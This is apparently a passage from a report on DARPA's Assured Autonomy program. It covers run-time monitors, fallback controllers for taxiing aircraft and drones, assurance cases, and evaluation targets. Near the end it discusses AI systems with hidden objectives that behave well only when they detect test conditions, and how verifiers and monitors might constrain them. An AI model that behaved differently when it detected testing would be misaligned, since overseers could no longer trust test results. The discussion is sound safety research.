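An unfamiliar image may also be harmless. In another experiment, black lines were painted on the road to steer a self-driving car off course. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. A network can also make a serious mistake on a familiar image, and this detector would not raise an alarm.

The monitor must also keep up with the camera, which supplies an image every 50 milliseconds. The SVDD version took about 2 milliseconds per image. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions, but 75 with twenty, which is too slow.

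### Handing over control

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can do something safer. Usually, a learned controller operates the vehicle while a monitor checks for danger. If it detects danger, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this idea to work from 1998 and describe an industry standard, first published in 2017, for using it in aircraft.

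Under the standard, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must be as trustworthy as the job requires, but the learned controller need not be. The aircraft may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect the learned controller's misbehavior and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can therefore replace the learned controller without certifying the whole aircraft again, which is a large advantage when networks change often.

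Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins Aerospace applied the standard to a taxiing aircraft. As in TaxiNet, a network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Four monitors check on it:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings to estimate the distance from the center line | By default |
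| Computer vision | Finds the center line with ordinary edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate | When neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To decide whether to resume after slowing or stopping |

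The contingency manager, a program that the Collins team generated from a formal specification together with a proof that it is correct, takes the best available position estimate and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The design falls back on the brakes rather than a second steering controller, since an aircraft stopped on a runway edge is much safer than one that has rolled off it.

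According to Collins Aerospace, the team demonstrated the design on Boeing's taxiing platform in the first phase of the program. The engineers used badly trained networks to provoke errors. One was trained only on morning images and then used to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no rates for missed dangers or needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not how reliably.

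For the second phase, Cofer planned a system to keep an aircraft clear of other traffic. Because an aircraft can rarely stop in flight, the fallback was a conventional collision-avoidance program.

### Switching early or late

A monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough to prevent an accident, but not so early that it keeps interrupting a controller that is working properly. The right moment depends on how far the vehicle can travel before the fallback takes effect.

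Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second with its nose turned slightly, so it drifts sideways at 1 meter per second. The system takes one second to react, and the brakes take four more to stop the aircraft. It drifts 1 meter during the reaction and, since its speed falls steadily, another 2 meters while braking. If the runway edge is 10 meters from the center line, the monitor has to order a halt by the time the aircraft is 7 meters from the center line. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 2 meters, it has to order the halt by an estimated 5 meters.

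At half the speed, the aircraft drifts at 0.5 meters per second and stops in two seconds, so it moves only 1 meter sideways before stopping. The monitor can wait until 7 meters to stop it, even with the same uncertainty. The slow command is therefore a useful compromise. It also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft may never have to stop.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, measured this trade-off using a robot programming framework that Assured Autonomy helped fund. Their monitor checks a drone at intervals of length Δ and hands control to a cautious controller if any possible command from the main controller could take the drone into an obstacle within 2Δ. The main controller regains control only once the drone is well clear, because control could otherwise switch rapidly back and forth at the handover boundary. A longer interval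 moves that boundary farther from the obstacles, so the cautious controller flies the drone more of the time.

On one short course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the fast controller, which could steer it into obstacles, and 24 seconds with only the safe one. With the monitor switching between them to protect the drone, it took 14 seconds, only 4 more than with the fast controller alone.

Desai and colleagues then ran the full system in simulation for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometers. The fallback controllers prevented 109 potential failures, and the main controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had signaled the handover, but the computer had not started the fallback controller in time.

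Desai and colleagues had proved that a correctly built system of this kind stays safe if every program runs on schedule. Their simulation ran on an operating system that does not ensure this, so the crashes do not contradict the proof. They expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. A monitor that checks only the drone's position would not detect that a program had run late.

Karsai and colleagues describe a different way to decide when to switch controllers, which they tried on a model car. Whenever the network issues a steering command, a program calculates every position the car could reach in the next moments if it followed the command. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, a slower controller takes over. The car collided only when it ran without this check. The calculation added 7 to 20 milliseconds on average, and because it treats the network as a black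 box, it is not affected by the network's size. It requires an accurate model of how the car moves.

Cofer asks whether the monitors and the fallback in all such designs can be simpler to verify than the network. If GPS and edge detection can locate an aircraft well enough to catch the network's errors, an engineer might wonder why the network is needed to steer it. One possible answer is that steering smoothly along a line takes a more precise position estimate than detecting that the runway edge is close. That answer works for runways, but it is less convincing for tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian, where the only good detector may be another neural network. Frequent fallback, which DARPA later complained about, also defeats the purpose of having a learned controller.

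### A small assurance case

Monitors and proofs each support a few claims about a vehicle, and the assurance case combines these claims. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in which the lowest claims rest directly on evidence and every other claim rests on the claims below it.

Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, give an example with two model cars, where the second must not run into the first. In simplified form, part of the case looks like this:

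| Claim | Support | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The second car keeps a safe distance | The three claims below, all of which must hold | The lighting is good enough for the sensors |
| The detector recognizes a car 0.1 to 1 meter ahead | Software tests | The camera is supplying images |
| The LiDAR measures distances up to 12 meters | Hardware and software tests | The scanning motor is working |
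| The braking program sends the right signal to the motor | Software tests | The track surface allows braking |

The monitors check the assumptions on which the assurance case depends. If someone turns off the lights, the detector's test results from a bright room are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim that the second car will keep its distance. In the dynamic assurance case that DARPA wanted, a monitor would report the failed assumption and a computer would withdraw or weaken that claim.

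### Generating a case from design models

Building such a tree by hand is slow, and a real vehicle needs a very large one. Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain (short for "assurance-based learning-enabled cyber-physical systems") was meant to help by keeping all the relevant information in one place. Engineers draw the vehicle's architecture as block diagrams, and use the same software to collect training data, train networks and their monitors, run verification tools and write assurance cases. The toolchain records which data and settings produced each network. Any claim in a case can link to the test or proof that supports it, so an engineer who retrains a network can trace which evidence is out of date.

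Ramakrishna and colleagues proposed to go further and generate the tree from these diagrams. Their method starts from the top claim and repeats three operations:

- **Seal** looks for evidence that directly supports a claim. If there is enough, that branch is finished.
- **Expand** applies when there isn't enough. It uses the diagrams to find which components the claim depends on, and adds a claim about each of them.
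- **Link** reuses a branch that the method has already completed elsewhere in the tree.

In the model car example, no direct evidence shows that the second car keeps its distance, so the method breaks that claim into smaller ones about detecting the first car, measuring the distance and braking. The distance measurement depends on the LiDAR, which has test results, so the method doesn't break that claim down further. If the method reaches a claim that it can neither support nor break down, it reports a gap. Finding these gaps may be more valuable than saving time, since a person writing a long document can easily overlook one.

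In 2020 an expert still had to write the top claim, judge whether the evidence was sufficient and list the assumptions, and the toolchain did not yet automate the three operations. The top claim is an obvious place for mistakes. The text requires the distance between the cars to stay above the safe minimum, but the printed formula reverses the inequality, so a generator working from the formula would have built a well-organized argument for the wrong requirement.

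The method also gives each case a confidence score. Experts rate the evidence on several features and combine the ratings. The LiDAR, for example, gets 0.8 for precision at up to 3 meters and 0.5 at 6 to 12 meters. Software written in C++ gets 0.8, and software written in Python gets 0.5. A claim takes the lowest score among the claims below it if it needs all of them, and the highest if any one of them is enough.

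These scores may help an engineer find the weakest evidence, but they are not probabilities of safety. If three independent claims each have a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 0.51, but the method gives 0.8. It also treats a stationary leading car and a moving one as alternatives and uses the higher of the two scores as the overall score, although the following car has to be safe in both situations.

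### Assurance as a running probability

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated something closer to a real probability, with funding from Assured Autonomy. They worked on a taxiing system like TaxiNet and chose a claim that a computer can check against data, namely that the aircraft is within 2 meters of the center line. What they call the assurance measure is the probability that this is true, given everything the system has observed so far:

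A(t) = Pr( |true distance from center line at time t| < 2 m | observations up to t )

To calculate A, they divided the width of the runway into nine strips and built a statistical model that assigns a probability to each. The model combines where the aircraft probably was a moment ago, the network's estimates of position and heading, and a separate estimate made from the camera image by 280 decision trees, which are simple learned classifiers. When a built-in detector flags an image as unfamiliar, the model gives the image less weight and spreads its probabilities more widely. A is the sum of the probabilities for the seven strips within 2 meters.

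Suppose the model estimates a 10 percent chance that the aircraft is outside the limit, and the next observations are four times as likely if it is outside as if it is inside. By Bayes' rule, that chance rises to (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1), or about 31 percent.

In Asaadi and colleagues' example, the model was about 95 percent confident that the aircraft was within 2 meters. They treated the claim as failed once the chance of the aircraft being outside that limit reached 30 percent. Their industrial partners helped set this threshold, using engineering judgment to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The model can also forecast A for the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-meter limit. The system turned the results into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

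To test the model, they compared its verdicts with those from the network's own position estimate, in conditions that neither had seen:

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Network: correct when inside limit | Network: correct when outside | Model: correct when inside | Model: correct when outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
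| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

In the most striking test, at midday under overcast skies, the network trained only in clear weather almost never detected that the aircraft was outside the limit, while the model almost always did. But the model also wrongly rejected a fifth of the moments when the aircraft was inside the limit, which could cause many needless stops.

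Asaadi and colleagues admit that this validation was not exhaustive. The model is also partly learned. Its decision trees were trained on images from the same environments as the network, so both could be wrong in a condition missing from those environments. The researchers accept that the model needs its own assurance, but they consider this easier to provide because the model is much simpler than the network, which has more than two million parameters.

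Only the number changes during a mission. Asaadi and colleagues think the written argument should stay the same, because it exists to persuade people, who can review it between missions. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) adds that if engineers have to revise an argument after the system enters service, it was not valid to begin with. This position is sensible, but updating only the number is considerably less than the computer-updated case DARPA described in 2017.

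### What a confidence figure can hide

Asaadi and colleagues' percentage covers only the aircraft's distance from the center line, and they explicitly leave out obstacles on the runway. It could easily be mistaken for the chance that the aircraft is safe. If the aircraft were heading straight for a fuel truck parked on the center line, the figure could still be 95 percent. The detector for unfamiliar images might respond to the truck and lower the figure, but nothing in the model represents a collision, and more data about the aircraft's position would only increase the model's confidence.

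In the measure's defense, Asaadi and colleagues present it as one part of an assurance case and use it only for properties that they can reasonably quantify. The full case should contain a separate claim about obstacles, with its own evidence, and reviewers are supposed to check that the list of hazards is complete.

Another reply, suggested in SRI International's *assurance cases*, is to express confidence that faults are absent as a subjective probability. Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that the case has left nothing out, and the vehicle is 95 percent likely to be safe if they are right. The overall chance of safety is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Reporting 86 percent is more honest than reporting 95 percent, but the 90 percent is a judgment about hazards nobody has thought of, and it can't be measured directly.

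The objection therefore seems correct about any figure that an operator sees without the argument behind it. It is much weaker against a figure that has a narrow label, such as "chance of being within 2 meters of the center line", and triggers a particular response. Operating experience can also help expose a missing hazard. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose using safety measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment for autonomous taxiing. Such measurements can correct an underestimated risk, but they help with an unlisted hazard only if someone investigates the incidents that the listed hazards do not explain.

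### Assurance cases in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to develop these ideas, but assurance cases that update themselves are still mostly proposals. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework with stages for design, operation and later changes to the system. During operation, the system would reopen a claim for review if confidence in it fell below that claim's minimum, such as 0.95.

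They have built only the design stage. Their software automatically rewrites part of an assurance case when one verification tool's results change, but engineers link a second tool's results by hand. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. They cite a survey that found keeping safety cases up to date is still largely manual, costly and prone to error.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also conclude in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for autonomous AI systems still has gaps compared with assurance for conventional safety-critical systems. They expect that combining extensions to existing methods could reduce these gaps.

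The idea has spread beyond vehicles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites both *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020), by Asaadi and colleagues, and a 2024 proposal for dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For a taxiing aircraft, engineers could choose a measurable quantity, such as distance from a line, and check it several times a second, but the equivalent for a general-purpose model is much less clear.

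## How Assured Autonomy was judged

XAI's evaluators had to run experiments on people, because an explanation is useful only if someone learns from it. Assured Autonomy seemed easier to score, because an evaluator can count how many variables a proof covers or measure how much computing power a monitor uses.

### The 2017 targets

Neema gave bidders a set of possible targets, which he labeled as illustrations:

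| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System dimensions | Over 10, without learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | None | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Monitoring overhead | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000 to 100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

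A dimension is roughly one quantity a verification tool has to track, such as a vehicle's speed or heading. Overhead is the extra computing the monitors use, as a share of what the system normally uses.

The boldest target was to cut physical trials to a thousandth of their usual number, from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. If a vehicle completes 100 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 percent of the time. After 10 trials without a failure, the limit is 26 percent. Proofs, simulations and monitors would therefore have to supply nearly all the evidence that the vehicle is safe. It would also be hard to confirm that they had done so, since the obvious check is to run the trials they were meant to replace.

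None of these figures was binding. Neema told bidders to develop "quantitative metrics specific to their approach" that fit the same general aims. This is reasonable for research, because a proof and an alarm have little in common to measure. But it also let one team report progress on scale by counting a vehicle's state variables and another by counting a network's parameters, so nobody could compare the two.

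### The first-phase demonstrations

The first phase ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes all three.

The aircraft had to follow a runway's center line and avoid obstacles while taxiing. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT worked with Boeing, first in a simulator and then on a small test aircraft. During the live exercise, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera feed, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. The obstacle test matters because Asaadi and colleagues' assurance measure for taxiing did not cover obstacles.

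The Army vehicle was a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL Laboratories first used its tools to look for situations where the learned components might behave unexpectedly, then confirmed in simulation that those situations led to unsafe behavior. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted LiDAR points into ground and everything else, so that the vehicle could recognize obstacles and drive around them on a planned path. HRL had also built a monitor to measure how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model. DARPA doesn't mention the researchers introducing any fault during the drive, so the demonstration is better evidence that the vehicle could drive than that the monitor could keep it safe when something went wrong.

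The undersea vehicle had to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked on it with Northrop Grumman. Operators normally give such a vehicle detailed instructions, but this one needed only basic guidance and did in one mission what usually takes several. Again, DARPA does not describe any deliberately introduced fault.

Karsai and colleagues describe some of the assurance work behind the undersea vehicle. They plotted their monitor's output and marked the moments when the vehicle lost sight of the pipe it was following. They also proved, for a model of the vehicle and one of its learned components, that it would not hit an obstacle during a single control step. The result is modest because a vehicle that is safe for one step may end up where it can't avoid a collision on the next.

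DARPA's announcement gives almost no numbers. It reports "significant performance improvements" for the Army vehicle and significantly less time and energy use for the undersea vehicle, without giving amounts. It also leaves out how many runs each vehicle made, how often the monitors missed a danger or stopped a vehicle for no reason, and how any result compares with the 2017 targets. Such figures may not belong in a press release, and the Berkeley team did publish detailed failure rates for TaxiNet in simulation. But the three live demonstrations show only that the tools could work on real vehicles, not how reliably they would do so.

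Neema himself said that important work remained before the technology would be ready for real use. He said the second phase would cover more hazards and improve how vehicles respond when something goes wrong.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Boeing and Collins also worked on keeping an aircraft clear of other traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes such a system, which flew on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021. The paper credits DARPA but doesn't name the program.

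The system's neural network takes eight numbers as input, including the speed and heading of both aircraft and the distance between them. It learned by reinforcement learning over about a million encounters in a simplified, two-dimensional simulator. The simulated aircraft was deliberately limited to turning at 3 degrees per second. The real one can manage 5, so it should be able to fly any route the network finds.

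The network helps plan the Cessna's route, and the aircraft's existing controller flies it. To plan a route, the software repeatedly runs the network and the simplified simulator together, producing 20 points that cover the next 400 seconds. Planning takes less than 60 milliseconds. This design is much easier to monitor than a network that issues one steering command at a time, because other software can check the whole route before the aircraft flies it.

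In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. However, the researchers had assumed only one other aircraft, which would not react and whose position and speed the system knew perfectly. They concluded that the failure rate was too high for the network to operate without a separate safety layer. They left the data from the real flight for another paper.

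Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how such a layer worked in a demonstration with two aircraft. The neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Software from Collins predicts where both aircraft will go under each proposal, assesses the results and selects a plan. The team tested this with encounters from various angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is a good test of the safety layer, but Cofer's slides give no success rates.

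The Collins researchers and Osipychev also examined Boeing's network with Marabou, a solver that splits a proof into cases. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Random simulation estimates how often the network fails, and the solver can identify the conditions under which it fails.

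### Results against the targets

Neema's schedule ended with a capstone demonstration in 2022. Searches of public sources have turned up no account of the demonstration, no retrospective like the one XAI's managers wrote, and no final report from any team. Such documents may exist, since Vanderbilt's extended contract ran until August 2024, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*.

Some published results can be roughly compared with the targets. Karsai and colleagues report that their monitors take about as long to run as the networks they monitor. That doubles the computing for the network, though the overhead for the whole vehicle would be smaller. The faster of the two detectors that Vanderbilt tested on rain needed only about 2 of the 50 milliseconds between camera images, or 4 percent, but it ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The separate check on a model car's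 steering added 7 to 20 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. Converting that into a share of the car's computing power would require knowing how often the check ran.

Judgments of scale depend heavily on whether one counts the size of the network or how much the proof covers. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai reports a proof for VGG16, a large image classifier with 138 million parameters, that took less than ten minutes on a single processor core. But the proof covers only one image with a tiny amount of one noise pattern added, while the 2017 target was about whole vehicles with several learned parts.

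Proofs about the network and vehicle together seem to have fallen far short of the first-phase target of 20 dimensions. The closed-loop tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared in 2026 could not verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The comparison used standard test problems rather than the program's own, and a team may have verified a larger system in an easier setting.

The assurance-case target is the hardest to assess. Vanderbilt built a framework called ReSonAte that estimates a vehicle's risk during operation. According to Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, such methods combine the system's current state, its monitors, its fault diagnosis and its surroundings. The page gives no figure for how many items of evidence the framework can handle. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which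 credits a DARPA contract, also explored ways to combine such evidence, using a simulated undersea vehicle that Northrop Grumman had helped develop. Neither source reports a case with 1,000 items or a number of physical trials saved.

Without a final evaluation, readers can't tell whether the program met its targets. The teams may have replaced those targets, as Neema had invited them to do. Published papers are also a selective record, because researchers are more likely to write up methods that worked. XAI's retrospective disclosed where that program had fallen short of its plan. If Assured Autonomy abandoned part of its own plan, the public record may not show it.

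### DARPA's assessment

The closest thing to an official verdict on Assured Autonomy is about two paragraphs in DARPA's call for a successor program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). DARPA credits Assured Autonomy with tools that explore a system's behavior before use, monitors that detect departures from expected behavior, ways to recover safely, and a framework for assurance cases. It also says advances in assurance have helped engineers find defects in learned components faster.

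DARPA says that even after finding a defect, engineers could still repair a network only by retraining it, which is "not guaranteed to eliminate defects" or to make the network work better in new situations. The TaxiNet experiments support this, since adding images of the runway crossing where the network was failing made it do worse overall. Engineers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the faulty lines and leaving the rest alone, but a network has no such lines, and training that corrects one answer can spoil others.

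DARPA's other complaint is that when a learned component often meets conditions it can't handle, the monitors keep switching control to a simpler fallback, which "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission". For example, a taxiing aircraft that stops whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar won't leave the runway, but it may also never reach its gate. Better monitors can prevent some needless stops, but necessary stops will remain frequent as long as the network is unreliable.

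DARPA had a reason to emphasize these problems because it was asking for proposals to solve them, but its complaints seem fair and match what the teams' own papers report. Its praise is harder to accept in full. DARPA writes that monitoring and recovery ensure safety during operation, but the simulated drone that SOTER protected still crashed when its computer started the fallback too late. The call also gives no figures for how often any vehicle used its fallback or how many missions failed as a result.

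### The successor program

Assured Autonomy had mostly accepted learned components as they were and collected evidence about them. Under ANSR, DARPA wanted researchers to change the components themselves by combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge, such as rules, maps and equations of motion. Engineers already have tools for checking such knowledge, and a vehicle that can reason about its surroundings might cope with situations missing from its training data.

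DARPA cited two early results as grounds for optimism. In one, a reinforcement-learning system learned policies as small programs, which people could read and verify, and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned in a scene, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percent in several cases.

DARPA also argued that industry could not keep improving AI by building larger networks, because of the data and computing they require. That argument has held up poorly, as general-purpose models have improved enormously since 2022. DARPA's narrower point, that military systems often have little training data and limited access to large computers, is stronger.

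The plan for judging ANSR was a clear improvement on Assured Autonomy's. This time DARPA set the metrics itself, while allowing for later refinement. It also planned a red team to attack the other teams' claims. The red team would change a scene, for instance by altering the kinds of people or vehicles in it and how they moved, and measure how much the system's performance dropped. The target was a drop of less than 5 percent. Assured Autonomy had evaluators at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army, but its 2017 plan did not include a separate team assigned to prove the assurance cases wrong.

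The test mission for ANSR was also much harder than following a runway. A drone would survey a crowded city without help and work out which people and vehicles were friendly, hostile or neutral. DARPA planned 48 months of work with a nominal start in January 2023, which would put the end of the final phase around January 2027. According to Cofer, Collins Aerospace continued its assurance work in ANSR with a project called NeuroSPAR.

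### Where the tools went

DARPA promised from the start to make the program's tools public, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in 2017. An undated DARPA abstract, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, says that the program released a toolbox through an online research community and planned another release through the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's main office for AI. It also lists a neural network verification competition among the program's efforts to build a research community. The competition was still running in 2026, and that year's results are the best public measure of the verifiers' progress.

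The program's public website has fared less well. In June 2026, the *Call for Papers* listing page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal consisted mostly of placeholder text in mock Latin, along with an invitation to a 2024 conference. The page's condition is weak evidence about the tools, because their developers also distribute them elsewhere. Vanderbilt's NNV, for example, has a recent new version and still competes against other verifiers. Vanderbilt also offers a software package, which it extended during the program, for simulating and controlling a small undersea vehicle.

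The program's undersea work is also used in teaching. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses its pipe-following vehicle as a case study because the vehicle has to cope with currents, sonar, poor communications and no GPS. The study combines an assurance case with checks on the learned components, fault-handling plans and monitoring during the mission.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was at least aware of the program. Its *Assured Autonomy* (2022) names William Martin as the program's lead and repeats the hope that engineers would build the tools into commercial and military design software. Like the office's summary of XAI, it contains no results.

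### Certifying aircraft

Aviation is a stricter test of the program's influence, because regulators must approve safety-critical software before an airline can use it. Cofer explains that the usual evidence does not work for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but almost any input exercises nearly all of a network's arithmetic, so full coverage is easy to achieve and means very little. Engineers also trace each line of code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a weight that came from training.

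By 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had issued draft guidance for machine learning, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was writing a certification process. Collins and EASA studied how mathematical proof could supply some of the evidence for certification. They used a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last and checked, among other things, that small changes in its inputs would not cause large changes in its estimate. Cofer's list of promising tools includes NNV, Marabou and the run-time architecture that Collins had demonstrated on a taxiing aircraft. This suggests that the research influenced how at least one large aviation supplier approaches certification, but it doesn't show that a regulator has approved anything based on the research.

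Cofer recommended starting with the easy cases. Where a failure would have only minor effects, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. For more critical jobs, he would limit certification to simple networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input. The collision-avoidance network, which has eight inputs, might qualify, but TaxiNet would not because it uses camera images. Cofer expected vision to remain a problem wherever aviation demands the highest assurance, although recognizing images is one of the main reasons to put a neural network on an aircraft.

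For complex neural networks, it may be more practical to certify the safeguards around them than the networks themselves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about the networks. It cites Auto GCAS, an existing system that takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the unpredictable controller it guards against is the human pilot. It is encouraging evidence for the general design, but its monitor has an easier task than one that must determine from a camera image whether the runway ahead is clear. Researchers are still investigating this approach, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers it as a way to certify neural networks.

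## Whether the assurance methods could reveal a system's objectives

Engineers can certify the safeguards around a network without knowing what the network has learned to aim for, but sometimes they still need to know. For example, two aircraft might each have a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and both might stay within 2 meters of the center line on every test runway. One network could be steering by the painted line and the other by the dark tire marks that landing aircraft leave, which run along the line on all those runways.

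Both networks have the same specified objective, but their operative objectives differ. The difference appears at an airport that has widened its runway on one side and repainted the center line 5 meters from the old one. The first aircraft follows the new line, and the second follows the tire rubber left along the old one.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives a simpler example, in which a programmer believes that an agent has learned to reach a goal square when it has learned to reach green squares. The paper recommends that engineers explicitly consider such errors, and tests for them, during assurance. Some of Assured Autonomy's tools would help with this much more than others.

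### What each tool would report

To prove the 2-meter limit, an engineer could replace the camera with a network that generates runway images, as in the verification competition. If that network learned from photographs of the tested runways, its images will always show the tire marks on the line. A verifier could then correctly prove the limit for both controllers.

The engineer could tell the controllers apart by adding an input that shifts the tire marks sideways and requiring the steering to stay the same when that input changes. The verifier would then find a counterexample for the second network. But an engineer who thought of adding that input would already suspect the tire marks.

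Falsification has a similar limitation. A search through weather, times of day and starting positions will never separate the marks from the line if the simulator stores each runway as a single picture with the marks already on it. If the simulator can shift the marks by up to 3 meters either way, the second aircraft will break the limit in about a third of random runs.

A shift of at most 1 meter would not make any run fail, but it would leave evidence, because the second aircraft's distance from the line would grow with the shift and the first aircraft's would not. The Berkeley team noticed a similar pattern when TaxiNet's scores varied with the time of day, which led them to the aircraft's shadow. This is good evidence that falsification can expose a cue nobody had thought of. The method worked in this case because the simulator drew the shadow separately and could switch it off.

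A detector for unfamiliar images would not distinguish the two controllers, because it calculates its alarm from the image alone. At the repainted runway, it might raise no alarm as the second aircraft headed 5 meters off course, since fresh paint and old rubber are both familiar. On a new runway without tire marks, it might stop the first aircraft unnecessarily.

A monitor that checks the aircraft's position by GPS would do better, because it would stop the second aircraft soon after it strayed. An engineer who investigated the stop might then work out the cause.

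The assurance case for the first aircraft might list the assumption that the paint is visible. The case for the second should also list the assumption that the tire marks lie along the paint, but the people writing it wouldn't know to include it. Vanderbilt's method for generating cases would not report the omission either, because the test results seem to support the claim that the network steers correctly. The two aircraft could therefore have identical assurance cases, even though the second aircraft's case is missing its most important assumption.

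### Limiting behavior instead

The best defense of these methods is that engineers may not need to know the objective. If a reliable position sensor and brakes enforce the 2-meter limit, the second aircraft will start to drift on the repainted runway and then stop. This is much stronger assurance than good results on tested runways, because the limit would hold even if the network's objective were to leave the runway.

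Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this idea to much more powerful AI. The group includes Sanjit Seshia, a member of the Berkeley team behind VerifAI. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

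The verifier has to approve the AI's outputs before they can affect the world. For a taxiing aircraft, the world model might be a runway map and equations for the aircraft's motion, and the verifier would check each steering command against the 2-meter limit. The guarantee would hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests partly because a system might have hidden objectives. It might recognize features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it detects them. Test results can't easily rule this out, because they predict later behavior only if later conditions resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Automated search that chooses new tests based on earlier results, as VerifAI's does, is at about level 4.

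But a proved limit prevents only the harms that someone has specified. If the tire marks on one runway ended after 500 meters, the second aircraft would stop there. It would be exactly on the center line, within the 2-meter limit, but the next aircraft to land could hit it. An engineer could add a rule against stopping on a runway, and would be much more likely to think of it after learning that the controller follows tire marks. Knowing the objective therefore helps engineers write the specification, even if the proof doesn't depend on that knowledge.

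### Objections about specifications and world models

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy an approximate definition may find some that cause harm. One remedy is to specify the behavior of the whole system rather than each part, as Boeing did with its distance limit for TaxiNet.

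A chatbot has no comparable distance to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they point out that checking this would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, so engineers would again have to find out what is going on inside the network.

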